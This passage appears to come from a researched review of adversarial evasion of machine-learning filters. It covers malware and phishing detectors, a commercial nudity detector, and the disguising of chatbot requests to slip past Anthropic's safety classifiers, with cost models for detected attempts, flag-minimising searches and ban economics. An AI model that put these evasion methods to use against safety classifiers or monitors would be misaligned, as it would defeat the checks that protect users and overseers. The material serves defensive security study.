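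For other kinds of attack the evidence is thinner. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Successful attacks that nobody notices go unreported, so the low counts are hard to interpret. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it doesn't add a second, independent search.

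A 2021 contest gives a better idea of how people choose a method. Contestants had to change ten phishing pages so that seven detectors passed them, without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability. Four teams succeeded on every page, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors using a large number of queries. But the contest ranked tied teams by fewest queries, so they dropped the plan when the public leaderboard showed that a rival had needed only a few hundred. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead and finished on day 42, the last day. The third-place contestant, working alone, used nearly twice as many queries but finished in 12 days. The 42 days exaggerate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see what others did, but judging by query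 count alone would still make the slower attack look easier.

### Are ordinary security measures enough?

Many people who build machine-learning systems give attacks on models a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues collected five studies from 2020 to 2022, and in one of them developers admitted that they had never thought about securing their models. This lack of concern isn't evidence that attacks are rare, because a company that never looks for them won't find many.

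Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, argued in 2022 that finding a change that fools a model is easy, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving the same telltale mark on all of them. Plenty of simpler attacks already got past detection, so Sophos had other priorities. This argument gets weaker as software becomes cheaper to write.

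*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could access their models and data. All six of the attacks that researchers study most, including evasion, model theft and membership inference, were possible in some of the respondents' systems. But research papers typically assumed that attackers could make more queries and see more of the training data than is realistic. Companies could still be at risk, since some attacks need few queries. The survey covered all kinds of AI projects, and people who run filters might have answered differently.

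Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the case for ordinary security measures into a formula. A robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily fool, is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training it can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Suppose that a standard model has accuracy A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack fools it. A robust model handles attacks as well as it handles any other input, but its accuracy is lower by z. If training is free and every error costs the same, the robust model is worth having only if

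z < A × p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it overall. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should choose the more accurate model and manage the risk by other means, such as cryptographic signatures that show whether somebody has altered the training data.

They also say this advice fails when an attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. A borrower who can't repay a loan may still return some of the money, but a fraudster who has moved it abroad won't. For many filters, attacks normally do much more harm than other errors. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack and all errors are equally harmful, then by the formula a robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack does a thousand times as much harm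 as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.6 points. Even that assumes that the robust model stops the attacks, which Raff and colleagues call optimistic.

Demonstrations against working products, such as Debenedetti and colleagues' attack on a nudity detector and the imitations of 11 antivirus products, show what a patient expert can do, but they don't show whether criminals would find it worthwhile. Published success rates can also be too high. Some papers report that black-box attacks on image classifiers succeed more than 95% of the time with under 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found them less effective against real cloud services and traced the difference to common mistakes in researchers' tests.

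Attackers don't need to compute gradients to benefit from testing against a filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which targeted a model that Gmail uses, points out that an attacker can try random changes and keep the best one. This search still relies on the filter's results, and AVCheck sold such results for years. Limiting what attackers can learn from tests therefore helps against simple methods like this as well as gradient-based ones.

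Attackers also change methods when they have to. Phishers on Facebook once sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. When filters began to catch these, the phishers broke up the text with punctuation and HTML tags and put some of it into images. Blurred logos were enough to confuse detectors in 2022, so they are a poor guide to what phishers would try against a detector that could read them.

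## A changed file or message must still do its job

A phishing page with an altered logo still has to persuade people to type in their passwords. An altered program still has to run, and a reworded request to a chatbot still has to get a useful answer.

A 2020 paper on attacks against Android malware detectors described the problem in general terms, and much of the later work on malware uses its definitions.

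### From a target vector back to a program

A detector turns a real object z, such as an app, into a vector x = φ(z) and scores the vector. An attacker who knows the model can calculate a change δ that would lower the score below the threshold. The attacker must then find an object whose vector is x + δ, which is usually the hardest part for programs.

An attacker may calculate which feature values would get past a detector, but there may be no file with those values. Suppose a detector records a file's length and the number of readable words in it. The calculation might show that a 2-kilobyte file with 40,000 words would pass, but a file that short can't hold that many words.

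Even if a suitable program exists, it can't be identified from the vector alone, because φ discards information. A filter that records only which words occur gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, attributes the inverse mapping problem to this loss of information.

φ also has no slope to follow. An image attack depends on knowing how the score changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. An app either asks for permission to use the camera or it doesn't, and three-tenths of a permission means nothing. The attacker can calculate how the score responds to the numbers in x. But φ is ordinary code that counts things and looks them up, so the calculation stops at the vector and never reaches the app.

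Image attacks avoid these problems because the classifier's input is a grid of pixel values, and any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a valid picture. Every step from the pixels to the score is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score and change that pixel directly, even though nobody can reliably work backwards from the network's own features to an image either. MalConv also reads raw input, the bytes of a file, but those bytes are codes rather than quantities, so 66 doesn't mean slightly more of whatever 65 means.

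A feature-space attack changes only the feature vector, while a problem-space attack produces an actual file or message. *PhantomCall* (2026), which describes an attack on Windows detectors, warns that changing the vector directly may not produce a valid program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that malware researchers therefore generally alter the programs themselves.

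Defenders can be misled if they confuse feature-space attacks, which change only the numbers a classifier receives, with problem-space attacks, which change the program itself. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained some detectors on feature-space attacks and others on problem-space attacks. Against real altered programs, those retrained on feature-space attacks were less effective or completely ineffective, and the gap between the two groups of detectors reached 96%. A likely reason is that many of the feature vectors used in retraining don't correspond to any program, so nobody could carry out those attacks.

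### Four constraints on the altered object

The 2020 group describes an attack as a sequence of transformations T that turns z into T(z), and sets four constraints on the result. For example, suppose an app store's classifier keeps listing a developer's cooking app under "shopping", and the developer wants it under "food".

- The developer can only use the transformations that are available. Adding recipes, pictures or whole screens is easy, but deleting the code that totals up the shopping list would break the app.
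- The altered app must preserve what the old one did. The group makes this precise with a set of tests: for every test, z and T(z) must give the same result. If the recipe for four people now lists flour for six, the attempt has failed.
- The result must be plausible to a person who looks at it. Three hundred copies of the word "soup" on the opening screen might change the label, but they would also drive users away.
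- The changes must survive preprocessing, meaning whatever the store does to an app before classifying it. If the store strips out files that an app never opens, and the developer put the extra recipes in such a file, the old label comes back.

Attack researchers have often neglected preprocessing. In a comparison of ten earlier attacks on images, sound, text and software, only four resisted any form of it. Some attacks succeed only because a model relies on irrelevant features. Researchers who attacked PDF malware detectors found that whether a file contained font data had been critical to the verdict, although fonts have nothing to do with malice. Such features are usually the first to change when developers improve a model, so an attack that depends on them may not work for long.

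The constraints also conflict. The safest way to change a program without breaking it is to add code that never runs, but clean-up tools look for such code. The 2020 group put its added code behind conditions that are always false but hard for analysis software to recognise as false.

### Side-effect features

Real changes usually have more than one effect. Suppose the app store's classifier adds up the weights of an app's features and lists the app under "shopping" if the total is above 0. The cooking app scores 1.5. A kitchen timer has a weight of −2, so adding one should bring the score to −0.5.

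The developer copies a timer from another app. It doesn't work without that app's alarm sounds, which have a weight of 0.3, and it comes with a banner that sells saucepans, which has a weight of 0.8. The score is 1.5 − 2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the app stays under "shopping". The sounds and the banner are side-effect features, which the 2020 group writes as η. They are features that change only because the object has to keep meeting the constraints. The attacker's problem is then to find the transformations that

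minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η), where T(z) meets all four constraints.

Side effects can also help the attacker, since nothing makes them follow the direction of δ or oppose it.

They are often large in practice. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that, to insert a single web address into an app, the 2020 method copied the entire block of code that contained the address, along with a component for reading information about the phone.

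The 2020 group held that an attacker generally can't calculate side effects in advance, even for a simple detector. Scano and colleagues show that for some detectors an attacker can. They build a table E with a row for every feature and a column for every possible transformation. An entry is +1 if the transformation adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 otherwise. If t is the list of transformations that the attacker applies, the new vector is roughly

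x′ = x + Et,

with a correction that keeps each value within its allowed range. For a classifier that adds up weights, the net effect of a transformation is the sum of the weights in its column. The timer's column adds up to −0.9. If a plain nutrition page also has a weight of −0.9 and brings nothing else with it, the two are equally useful, and adding both takes the cooking app to −0.3.

With such a table, an attacker can use gradients again, almost as in attacks on image classifiers. For the simple Android detector in the 2020 study, matching pieces of text was enough to fill in the table. Filling it in would probably be much harder for a detector that uses EMBER features, because adding almost anything to a file slightly shifts hundreds of byte statistics.

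### When an attack exists

One of the two results the 2020 group proved is that a program can be altered to evade the classifier only if a feature-space attack that respects the constraints also succeeds. If no permitted feature vector scores below the threshold, no altered program will either. An attacker, or a defender testing a model, can therefore check this quickly before the slow work of altering real files.

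A feature-space attack is sufficient if the attacker can also change any feature of the real object by any amount. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Programs almost never do, so the attacker has to search for a change that works and may not find one.

*Phantomware* (2026) concludes that defenders who use attacks to produce extra training examples will get none from some malware, whatever the search method, because no evasive version exists within the allowed changes. For other files, the number of examples depends on the method.

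The changes a researcher allows determine whether any version of the file or message can evade the classifier and still work. If a search over a few kinds of change finds no such version, a malware author who can rewrite the program may still find one.

### The Android experiment of 2020 and its successors

The 2020 group tested these ideas on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. It attacked DREBIN, a research detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains and adds up their weights. It also attacked a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The researchers split the apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date, so that natural changes in malware over time couldn't help the attack.

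The attack copied working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and the hardened version detected 4,108. For both detectors, the group produced an evasive version of every detected app that the copying software could process without an error, even when they aimed for a score well inside the harmless range instead of just under the threshold. Most apps took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than about 33 minutes.

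The hardened detector forced the attack to change more features. But each copied piece brought many features with it anyway, and the finished apps differed little from those that evaded plain DREBIN. Counting changed features had made the defence look stronger than it was. A revised version of the study, published in 2025, used about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, and the attack again evaded both detectors. The revised study also tested retraining as a defence.

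The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the copying software failed. The group ran only a smoke test on the altered apps, checking that they would install and start.

Scano and colleagues argue that such tests have misled the field. They reviewed ten attacks on Android detectors published between 2017 and 2023, and none had compared what an app did before and after the change. Malware often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even if its harmful part no longer works. They judge that the 2020 method and others that copy large pieces often fail to produce a working app. Methods that make a few small changes usually keep the app working, but they are less likely to fool detectors that look at many kinds of features.

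Their own attack makes many kinds of small changes and discards any that stop the app from building. They run the original and altered apps on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently on a simulated one. They check that the altered app doesn't crash, that the added code stays inactive, and that the functions the original called still appear. They report high evasion rates against four detectors and about half as many detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

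Scano and colleagues have an interest in showing that rival methods fail, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Their point about testing doesn't depend on the comparison, since it follows from the checks reported in the earlier papers.

### Programs that behave differently on every run

A behavioural detector is harder to attack in one respect, because the attacker doesn't fully control its input. The order of a program's calls to Windows depends on factors such as network speed, what else is running and how the computer divides up processor time. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) found in *Tarallo* that a change designed for one run of a malicious program could fail on the next.

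One attack on malware detectors only adds calls, since removing one could break the program. In feature space, where the attack changes the recorded list of calls but not the program itself, it fooled a neural-network detector with 97% of 2,708 malware samples while adding at most 20% more calls. It needed 27 extra calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

The researchers recorded each program five times to account for variation between runs. They planned the changes from either the longest recording or all five together, then altered the programs and ran them again. The table gives the share of these new runs that the detector labelled harmless.

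| Test on real programs | Planned from the longest run | Planned from all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Known detector, at most 5% extra calls, about 6 to 9 kinds of call available | 99% (72 of 73) | 89% (80 of 90) |
| Known detector, at most 120% extra calls, any number of kinds | 57% (806 of 1,414) | 65% (1,018 of 1,571) |
| Unknown detector with a 10% false positive rate | 47% (54 of 115) | 58% (33 of 57) |

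The paper's summary gives a success rate of "up to 99%" on real programs, which comes from the 73 runs in the first row. The 57% and 65% are better estimates of the attack's success rate on malware in general, and both are well below the 97% in feature space.

The test conditions in the last row favour the attacker. The unknown detector's developers had recommended a false positive rate of 0.1%, but at that setting it didn't reliably recognise even the unaltered malware. Digregorio and colleagues therefore loosened the setting until the detector wrongly flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs. No antivirus company could sell such a product, so these results are weak evidence about commercial behavioural detectors.

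Digregorio and colleagues found that the altered malware kept its function in 89% of cases. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so they compared recordings of the calls each program made. They checked that every call present in all runs of the original appeared in at least one run of the altered version. They consider 89% a lower bound, since some calls may have gone missing by chance. But the test is lenient, because a function that works in only one of five runs still passes. If evasion and working function are independent, about 58% of runs in the second row's better case would both evade detection and keep the malware's function.

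### Why the change need not be small

None of the four constraints limits the size of the change. In the small-change model of image research, the limit ε on the size of the change covers two of them, because a picture that has barely changed still shows the same thing and nobody will notice the difference. A researcher can check directly whether a changed program still works by running it. The victim of a fake Flash update never saw an earlier version, so the file can triple in size without affecting the attack.

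A small change can even do more damage to a program than a large one. Changing one byte may break a program, whereas the 2020 attack added large amounts of code that, if it worked as intended, left the program's behavior unchanged.

Large changes can make an altered app stand out among harmless apps. Avoiding this is a different requirement from staying close to the original. In early trials, the 2020 attack tended to add too many permissions, so the researchers allowed each copied piece to add at most one, and none that Android lists as dangerous. On the general statistics they checked, most of the finished apps fell within the normal range for harmless ones.

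More changes also mean more chances to break something. A 2017 Android attack broke most of the apps it altered, typically after about ten modifications, but needed more than fifty to evade the hardened detector. This is probably why Scano and colleagues still limit the number of transformations, although their limit is unrelated to how the app looks to a person.

Criminals have more freedom than these experiments allow. *PhantomCall* requires an altered program to keep both its harmful payload and its behaviour when it runs, which is a sensible rule for a fair experiment. But a criminal only needs the part that makes money. A fake Flash update can lose its progress bar, or become a fake printer driver, and still do its job. Researchers also tend to alter finished programs, because they rarely have the source code. Malware developers can edit the source code and rebuild the program, which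 should avoid many of the errors that break copied apps. So a low rate of working programs in a study may reflect the limits of the researchers' tools more than the safety of the detector.

### Content has to work on people

A changed post, email or picture must keep its meaning, as judged by a reader. It doesn't have to run like a program, and any string of characters is a valid message.

One wrong character in a program's code can stop it from working at all, but people still understood the phishing page that asked for a "Passwrd". A message loses effectiveness gradually as it is changed, as with the lost sales in the 2004 spam game.

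Readers tolerate more disguise in a message when they want what it offers. Someone looking for a banned drug will make an effort to read a garbled advert. The target of a phishing email has no such motive and may take odd spelling as a warning, so the phisher has to fool both the filter and the reader with the same message.

It is hard to test whether an altered message keeps its meaning. Researchers can run the original and altered versions of a program and compare recordings of their behavior, but no software can reliably tell whether two messages mean the same to a reader. For text, researchers therefore use approximations, such as replacing words only with others of similar meaning, and sometimes ask volunteers whether the result looks natural. The reported success rate is reliable only if the approximation is. If a third of the messages that passed the filter no longer make sense, they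 should not count as successes, and the filter may have been right to pass them.

Preprocessing usually shrinks and compresses pictures, which can erase a delicate pattern of pixel changes. A crop or a change of colours survives this, and viewers of an online advert will hardly mind either change.

### Disguise makes an AI model's answers worse

An attacker must disguise a request to a chatbot so that the filter doesn't recognise it but the chatbot still understands it well enough to answer. The answer may need a disguise too, and decoding the request and encoding the answer can make the answer worse.

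Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two disguises that attackers had used against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. The model answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and could reason before choosing. It got 74.2% right without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

The raw scores understate the loss, because each question has four options and random guessing scores 25%. If the model guessed at random whenever it did not have the answer, it had the answer to about 66% of the questions without a disguise, 32% under the milder disguise and 10% under the harsher one. That is a drop of about half under the milder disguise and about 85% under the harsher one.

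Errors also accumulate over a long task. In a five-step task where each step is as hard as one of these questions and errors are independent, the model would get every step right about 22% of the time without a disguise, about 3% under the milder disguise and about 0.4% under the harsher one. A novice following the answers would usually end up with something that doesn't work.

Multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for the long, practical answers an attacker would want, and a disguise could reduce the quality of those answers by more or less than it reduced the test scores. Cunningham and colleagues also tested only one model, Claude Opus 4, which is now well behind the best. A stronger model might lose less of its ability when it works with disguised text. Even if it lost the same proportion, it would have more left, so a loss that made Claude Opus 4 nearly useless to an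 attacker might not do the same to its successors.

Because disguising a request can damage the model's answers, a disguise can get past the classifier and still leave the attacker with little of use. A filter that catches every light disguise forces attackers to use heavier ones, which tend to damage the answers more. How much this helps depends on how badly the mildest disguise that still works damages the answers. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the difference between their two results because attackers can probably develop new disguises that do less damage.

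## Every detected attempt has a price

An attacker usually needs several tries to find a disguise that gets past the filter, and the filter flags some of those tries. A flag can lead to the loss of the attacker's account, but for years research on attacks that use only the model's decisions counted flagged and unflagged queries equally.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a score that charges extra for flags:

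cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

An attack that makes Q_total queries, of which the model flags Q_flagged, has a total cost of Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged. Every query costs c₀, which covers things like bandwidth and a share of the daily upload limit. Each flag costs a further c_flagged, mostly because of the risk of a ban, and c_flagged is much larger than c₀ on a filter that punishes violations. If c₀ is 1 unit and c_flagged is 1,000, an attack with 2,000 queries and 1,000 flags costs 1,002,000 units, and one with 20,000 queries and 100 flags costs 120,000. The second attack needs ten times as many queries but costs about an eighth as much.

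The researchers first measured how many flags existing attacks produced. They attacked an ordinary image classifier and treated each photograph's original category as the banned one. If an attack started from a picture of a cat, every query the model labelled "cat" counted as flagged. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to find a small enough change. Two rows use the largest change to any pixel as the measure of size, and the others use straight-line distance.

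| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| RayS (largest pixel change) | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| HopSkipJump (largest pixel change) | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |

The model flagged at least half of the queries in every row. Attacks that needed fewer queries also produced fewer flags, so earlier researchers had unintentionally been reducing flags. But even RayS, the most efficient attack, produced 244 flags for a typical picture.

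### Eggs and floors

Much of the waste comes from a step that most of these attacks repeat. The attacker has a picture that the model flags and an altered version that it passes, and tests blends of the two to find where the verdict changes. That point shows how little alteration is enough to get past the model. The usual method is binary search, which tests the middle blend, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. It needs very few queries, but about half of them are flagged.

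Debenedetti and colleagues recognised this as an old puzzle in which someone with a few identical eggs must find the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg survives a fall. An egg that survives can be dropped again, but a broken one can't. In the attack, the floors are the blends and a broken egg is a flagged query. Brilliant's *Egg Dropping*, which they cite, explains why binary search is a poor plan when eggs are scarce. If the first egg breaks halfway up, a person with one egg left has to try the lower floors one at a time, since breaking the last egg too early would leave the answer unknown.

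Suppose the building has 1,000 floors and the highest safe floor is 700. Binary search finds it in 10 drops and breaks 4 eggs, at floors 750, 718, 702 and 701. With two eggs, a person can drop the first from every 32nd floor until it breaks at 704, then drop the second from each floor from 673 upwards until it breaks at 701. That takes 51 drops. With one egg, the only method guaranteed to work is to try every floor from the bottom up, which takes 701 drops.

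The next table compares the three methods when c₀ is 1. The drop counts are the maximum for each method, but the 5 broken eggs for binary search are an average.

| Search over 1,000 steps | Queries | Flags | Cost if a flag costs 1 | Cost if a flag costs 100 | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 15 | 510 | 50,010 |
| Two-stage | 63 | 2 | 65 | 263 | 20,063 |
| One by one | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

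Binary search has the lowest total until a flag counts as much as about 18 normal queries, because 10 + 5 × 18 is about the same as 63 + 2 × 18. Above that, the two-stage search has the lowest total until a flag counts as much as about 940 queries, and then the one-by-one search does. These thresholds assume the worst case, but the slower methods usually finish sooner. On average the two-stage search needs about 32 queries and the one-by-one search about 500, which lowers the thresholds to roughly 7 and 470.

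With two eggs, shrinking steps work better than equal ones, and lecture slides from Williams College (2026) recommend them. The first jump is x floors, the next x − 1, then x − 2, so each extra drop of the first egg leaves one fewer floor to test with the second. For 1,000 floors, a first jump of 45 is enough, and the search never takes more than 45 drops.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) introduced a more flexible search that adjusts to the cost of a flag. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point one tenth of the way from the harmless end, where the chance of a flag is 1 in 10 if the verdict is equally likely to change at any step. It then tests a tenth of the way along the remaining interval, and so on. With equal costs this becomes binary search, and with an infinite cost for a flag it becomes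 the one-by-one search. At a cost ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

### What the cautious attacks saved

After finding the point where the verdict changes, the attacker has to decide which direction to move the picture in. Many attacks do this by testing lots of slightly different pictures near that point and noting which ones pass.

The number of flags from these yes-or-no tests is hard to reduce. Each test has roughly even odds, so it gives about one bit of information, and about half of the tests produce a flag. The attacker therefore learns about two bits per flag. A one-by-one search over 1,000 steps yields about ten bits for a single flag, because it picks out one position in 1,000. HopSkipJump used 93% of its queries on the yes-or-no tests, so careful searching could spare it few flags. OPT, an older attack, used 98% of its queries to measure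 distances and had much more to gain.

Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the binary searches in several attacks with cautious ones. In HopSkipJump, they also replaced the yes-or-no tests with OPT's distance measurements. In RayS, they could often avoid a flag altogether by stopping a search as soon as a new direction was clearly better than the old one. The table compares each version with the original attack on the ordinary image classifier.

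| Attack and search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, one by one | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times more |
| RayS, two-stage | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
| OPT, one by one | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times more |
| OPT, two-stage | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times more |
| Sign-OPT, one by one | 1.8 times fewer | 387 times more |
| HopSkipJump, one by one | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times more |
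| HopSkipJump, two-stage | 1.3 times more | 30 times more |

Across all their tests, the one-by-one versions reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, which started out with the most flags. Cautious OPT still needed 686 flagged queries, only 1.4 times fewer than plain HopSkipJump. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, the upper limit on flags is lower for OPT's way of choosing a direction than for HopSkipJump's, by a factor that grows with the square of the number of pixel values. The gain in practice was far smaller.

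The two-stage RayS is the clearest success, because it improves on the original in both columns and would be worth using whatever a flag costs the attacker. The benefit of the cautious HopSkipJump is much more doubtful. It avoided about 340 flags per picture but added about 1.1 million unflagged queries, or about 3,300 for each flag avoided. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that the straight-line-distance attacks are probably not cost-effective against real systems.

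Salmani and colleagues changed how these attacks choose a direction. They took the test pictures from slightly further inside the harmless region, so that the model flagged fewer of them, and gave each flagged result more weight to correct for the shift. When a flagged query cost two or five times as much as an unflagged one, the gains were small. When it cost 100 or 1,000 times as much, the attacks needed up to 40% less alteration for the same total cost. They also beat the cautious HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted toward the cost. All the tests used research models and assumed prices. The method also relies on the boundary being nearly flat close to the picture, which may not hold for every model.

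### A commercial nudity detector

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial online nudity detector, which rates each picture from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to show adult content. They counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. To avoid collecting explicit material, they used 200 pictures from a standard research collection, all rated very likely to be explicit by another nudity classifier.

To bring the median alteration down to the target size, the cautious RayS needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, while the original needed 225, 172 of them flagged. Under the cost formula, the cautious version has the lower total even if a flag adds only as much as one normal query. The altered pictures were visibly different but kept their content.

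The detector was much harder to evade than the research models, and the researchers think this was because image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most attacks calculate with fractions and search in steps far smaller than one unit, so their queries can't be sent to a real service exactly as calculated. RayS normally searches in steps of a quarter of a unit, and the researchers had to increase this to a full unit.

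Larger steps make the search shorter, since there are now 255 possible alteration sizes to search instead of 1,000. This is probably why the cautious version needed only 38% more queries than the original, when it had needed two to three times as many on the research models. But larger steps also make the attack miss small improvements. RayS keeps a new direction only if a smaller alteration then gets the picture through. If a new direction reduces the alteration needed from 20.8 units to 20.2, the attack can't detect the improvement, because both numbers round up to 21. On the research models, the attack needed between 103 and 181 flags to reduce the alteration to 8 units per pixel. On the commercial detector, it had reduced the alteration only to 32 after 79 flags.

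Flags carried no penalty in this experiment. The service expects customers to send it explicit pictures, so nobody lost an account, and it charges the same for every query. The experiment measured how many flags an attack needs, but not whether a platform would have let the attacker continue that long.

### What a flag costs on a real platform

Some platforms publish enough of their rules for a rough estimate of the penalty for a detected attempt. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first violation on Facebook usually brings a warning, and the second through sixth can lead to the loss of features such as posting in groups. After the seventh, the user can't post anything for a day. The ban lasts three days after the eighth violation, a week after the ninth and 30 days after the tenth. Meta disables accounts that keep breaking the rules after repeated restrictions, and it punishes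 some serious violations more severely from the start.

A platform can't simply ban people at the first flag, because some flags are wrong. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a user uploads 2,000 innocent photographs a year. The filter will flag two of them on average. If every flag counted as a violation and the mistakes were independent, about 86% of such users would get at least one violation in a year, but only about 1 in 220 would get seven or more. Tolerating several violations protects these users, but it also lets attackers fail a few times on each account before they lose it.

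Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that an attacker would abandon an account after seven flags. To get one picture past a filter like the commercial detector, the cautious attack would need 12 accounts and the original would need 25. They estimated that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a normal query, based on Facebook's limit of 1,000 photos per album and a limit of 2,400 posts a day on the social network X. This assumes that accounts are the main expense and that the attack takes no more than a few days. The cautious HopSkipJump needed 3,300 extra queries for each flag it avoided, which falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether it would be cheaper than the original attack.

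Salmani and colleagues object that unflagged queries also constrain an attacker, because an attack with a million of them would run into the daily limit. They calculate that 100 flags would use up 10 accounts on X, while a million unflagged posts at 2,400 a day would need about 400. The estimate of 400 assumes that the attacker switches to a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. An attacker with only 10 accounts could wait for the limit to reset each day, but the attack would take about six weeks. In either case, the unflagged queries take more accounts or time than the flags do, although each query uses only a small part of an account's daily limit.

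*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on public rankings in which people vote for the better chatbot, gives a formula that helps put a monetary price on detected attempts. The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of votes divided by the votes allowed per account, rounded up. The total cost is that number multiplied by the price of an account, plus the cost of the votes themselves.

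The same reasoning applies to a filter. If an account costs p and survives m flags, each flag costs p/m. If the account allows u harmless posts before the attacker needs another, each harmless post costs p/u. A flag therefore costs u/m times as much as a harmless post, whatever the price of the account. At 2,400 posts a day and seven flags, that ratio is about 340 for an account used for one day and about 1,030 for one used for three. In the 1,000-step search, these ratios fall in the range where the two-stage search is cheapest or close to the point where trying every step becomes cheaper.

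Cheap accounts therefore make every attack cheaper, but they don't change which attack is best as long as accounts are the main cost. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports on a market for the text-message codes that platforms use to check that a new user is a real person. Between July 2024 and July 2025, a code for a Meta account cost an average of $0.08 worldwide, and one for an X account cost $0.10. At $0.08, the 25 accounts for the original attack would cost $2 and the 12 for the cautious attack about $1. Saving $1 per picture hardly justifies designing a better attack, though it could add up for somebody with thousands of pictures.

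A useful account costs more than the code used to verify it. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier's codes and over 90% with another's. A new account may also face stricter checks than an old one. Prices vary by country. A code costs $4.93 on average in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, and $0.26 in the United States. At the Japanese price, the 25 accounts would cost about $123. The researchers argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation, and in April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against "SIM farms", which hold thousands of cards to produce these codes. But a Facebook account registered in one country can post about another, so attackers can mostly buy codes where they are cheapest.

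Companies that run chatbots also rely on bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day. The number covers violations of every kind and doesn't show how many of these users were testing a filter.

Some customers can easily withstand such bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Its customers weren't trying to get past a filter; they wanted large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models. But someone who controls 20,000 accounts and can accept seven flags on each would lose little from a few hundred flags per attack.

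*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that an attacker who keeps switching accounts has to find new payment and verification details, and that the switching itself can look abnormal to the company. The paper still treats monitoring individual users as a baseline, partly because companies have disrupted sophisticated campaigns by finding and banning the accounts behind them.

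### Where flags cost nothing, and where they cost too much

The argument that every detected attempt hurts the attacker fails when nobody punishes failed attempts. For example, attackers can test against an antivirus product on their own offline computer, and the private testing services described earlier sold much the same ability. In these cases, c_flagged is close to zero, binary search is the best method, and a cautious attack wastes time.

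Owners can also give attackers this freedom by accident. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers from Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security firm, was putting its spam model's scores in the headers of scanned messages. By sending many emails, the researchers collected enough scores to train a substitute model, which they could then attack offline. In a 2018 criminal case, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone to feed computer-animated photographs into a facial-recognition check. They could apparently try as often as they liked with no penalty, and they used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

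A substitute model reduces the number of flags an attacker triggers, but it doesn't always eliminate them. A transfer attack built on a substitute that somebody else trained needs no test queries to the target, though it succeeds less often than an attack tuned to the target. If the attacker has to train the substitute on the target's verdicts, some of the training examples must be ones the target flags. Debenedetti and colleagues left open how many flagged examples that would take.

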